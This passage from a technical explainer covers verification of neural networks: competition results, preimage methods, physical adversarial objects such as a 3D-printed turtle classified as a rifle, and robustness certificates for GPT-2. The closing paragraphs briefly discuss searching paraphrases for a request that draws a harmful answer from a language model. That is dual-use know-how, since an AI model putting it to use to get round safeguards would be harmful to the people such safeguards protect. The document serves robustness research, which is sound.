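A smaller box is usually easier to prove because fewer neurons switch on or off inside it. The method by Duong and colleagues therefore looks for newly stable neurons after each split. Together with parallel search and restarts, this let it solve 12 times as many problems as the earlier NeuralSAT. A 2026 competition test instead rewrites a network, without changing its outputs, so that more neurons can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

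The competition results suggest that finding counterexamples is easier than proving that none exist. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Agate, an early-stage tool that uses interval arithmetic with splitting, found 254 proofs. One would expect this order from the tools' bounds, although the tools also differ in other ways. In a search for a stable counterexample, an attack can therefore also refute most bad candidates, leaving the verifier to prove the promising ones.

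If this route fails, a stable counterexample may still exist. The attack may have missed a fault, the centre may have been badly placed, or the verifier may have run out of time on a box that was stable. A negative answer from GearSAT-δ would show that there is no stable counterexample (up to δ).

### Searching for whole regions

Some methods look for a failing region without choosing its size in advance. To find the provably robust adversarial examples introduced earlier, Dimitrov and colleagues first collect many points where the classifier fails and fit a region around them. This region usually contains some correctly classified points, so they shrink it step by step until a verifier can prove that the classifier fails at every point in it. At each step, an optimiser keeps the region as large as it can.

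The largest regions they report contain about 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images for changes in pixel brightness and about 10⁵⁹⁹ for geometric changes such as rotation. These numbers are so large mainly because images have many pixels. If each of 784 pixels can take six neighbouring brightness values, that already gives about 10⁶¹⁰ images. For a comparison with SMLP, a region's side lengths are more informative than its volume, because the shortest side limits the stability radius.

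Another approach approximates the *preimage* of a bad output, the set of all inputs that produce it. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska use CROWN-type linear bounds to build flat-sided regions that lie entirely inside the preimage, so every input in them is certain to produce the bad output. Where the regions fit the preimage poorly, they split the inputs or the neurons into cases and repeat the calculation.

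It is then easy to extract a stable counterexample. If a region consists of all x with aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ for every side i, a box with centre c and radius r fits inside it exactly when

aᵢ · c + r‖aᵢ‖₁ ≤ bᵢ for every i,

where ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in aᵢ. These conditions are linear in c and r, so a standard optimiser can find the largest box immediately.

However, splitting can hide a wider box. On the example network, splitting where neurons switch on divides the plateau's violating interval into three pieces, the largest from 6 to 8. The largest box inside a single piece therefore has radius 1, although a box spanning all three can have a radius of up to 1.333.

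The early preimage methods were practical only for small networks. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025) report at least a tenfold speed-up on control problems and extend the method to convolutional image networks.

Of the tools in the 2026 competition, NNV can calculate the complete set of counterexamples for some networks, and CORA repeatedly tightens an outer boundary around the unsafe inputs. An outer boundary can't prove that a point is stable, because it may also contain safe inputs, but it can help show that no stable counterexample exists. For example, if it confines all violations of the example network to the intervals from 1.9 to 2.1 and from 5.6 to 8.4, neither interval can contain a region of radius 1.5. For networks with many inputs, though, the boundary may consist of many pieces, which makes it hard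 to tell whether a box fits into their union.

### Failures that survive in the physical world

Long before verifiers could handle such regions, researchers made physical objects that fooled a classifier from many angles. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues started from the observation that an ordinary adversarial picture often stops working when the camera moves. They therefore chose the object's texture x to maximise

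the average, over random transformations t, of log P(target label | t(x)),

while keeping the texture close to the original. The transformations included changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting, as well as errors in the printed colours.

The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. They also designed a baseball to be classified as an espresso, and the classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10.

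This gives some support to the argument that failures across a region reproduce better, since the researchers optimised over a simulated range of conditions and the failures then appeared in real photographs. But a high average doesn't guarantee failure at every point. In the example network, the average output for inputs within 0.5 of 5.9 is 1.23, which is above the limit, but the output at the left end of this region is only 0.6. Averaging does filter out the spike, because the average over a region of the same size around it is 0.2. Averaging is therefore a good way to choose a centre for the verifier to check.

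### Realistic changes to a picture

For a circuit, a box of settings has a clear meaning because each side is the tolerance of one part. For a picture, the usual box lets each pixel change independently by a small amount, such as one brightness level out of 255. This box includes patterns of noise that no camera would produce, but excludes a shift of the whole picture by one pixel, which can change the brightness at an edge by a hundred levels or more. A counterexample that is stable in this box may therefore disappear when the camera moves slightly.

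One test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is meant to represent camera movement. Its designers calculated how an indoor scene changes as the camera moves or turns, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier then checks all images whose pixel values lie within these ranges. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

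The box is also much larger than the set of real views, because it lets 5,376 pixel values vary independently while the camera moves along a single line. A search can therefore miss a failure that affects every real view, just as it can with the two resistors that drift together.

Putting a generator in front of the classifier, as in the experiments with decoders, avoids this problem. In a test by the Marabou team, a network slants a handwritten digit by an amount that depends on a few hidden numbers, and the verifier checks all values of these numbers within a ball. Six tools solved all 72 problems. A stable counterexample here would be a ball of slants for which the classifier gets every picture wrong. However, the classifier in this test recognises nothing more complicated than digits.

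### Words and sentences

Text is harder because words don't vary continuously. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a verifier can perturb these numbers. But a point between the embeddings of two words usually corresponds to no word. If the model fails only at such points, no text that someone could type will cause the failure.

For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the designers dealt with this by starting from real sentences. One classifier has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another when a user asks for medical advice. The designers altered each sentence in several ways, from introducing spelling errors to having a language model paraphrase it completely, and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting embeddings. The classifier should give the same answer everywhere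 in the box.

The classifier failed somewhere in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, and a simple gradient attack found a violation in each of the 662. The results don't show how many of these violations correspond to a possible sentence. A classifier that failed throughout a box would also fail on all the rewritten sentences inside it, so a stable counterexample as large as a box would be a genuine fault. But running the classifier on those sentences would reveal the fault without a solver.

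The network in this test has only 4,000 parameters. The far larger model that produces the embeddings isn't part of the verified problem. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* calls this kind of gap a major problem for the field. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition.

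*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks a complete language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tests whether the most likely next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. The method certified 20 of 50 samples for changes within a radius of 0.002 around the original embeddings. A change this small is unlikely to reach the embedding of any other word.

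These certificates are also weaker than a solver's proof because they rely on an estimated error, which the method multiplies by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at this radius, but testing exposed some false certificates. A factor of 2 removed all the known false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good empirical support, but the tests could have missed a point where a certificate fails.

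Choosing the assertion is also difficult. "The next token stays the same" is precise, but a model can change one word without changing the answer's meaning, or keep the first word and then give a harmful answer. Dolcetti and colleagues note that properties of generated content are harder to formalise than a correct label. An assertion such as "the model never explains how to make a weapon" needs a second program to judge the answers. If that program is a neural network, a solver may find a text that the program misjudges instead of a failure of the language model.

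For text, a more natural stable counterexample would be a request that produces a harmful answer however one words it. The region would then be a finite set of paraphrases instead of a ball, but even that set can be too large to test completely. A sentence with 20 words, each with five interchangeable options, has about 95 trillion versions, and running 1,000 of them per second would take about 3,000 years. Testing a random sample is feasible, but as with the bench tests, it can only estimate what share of the versions fail.
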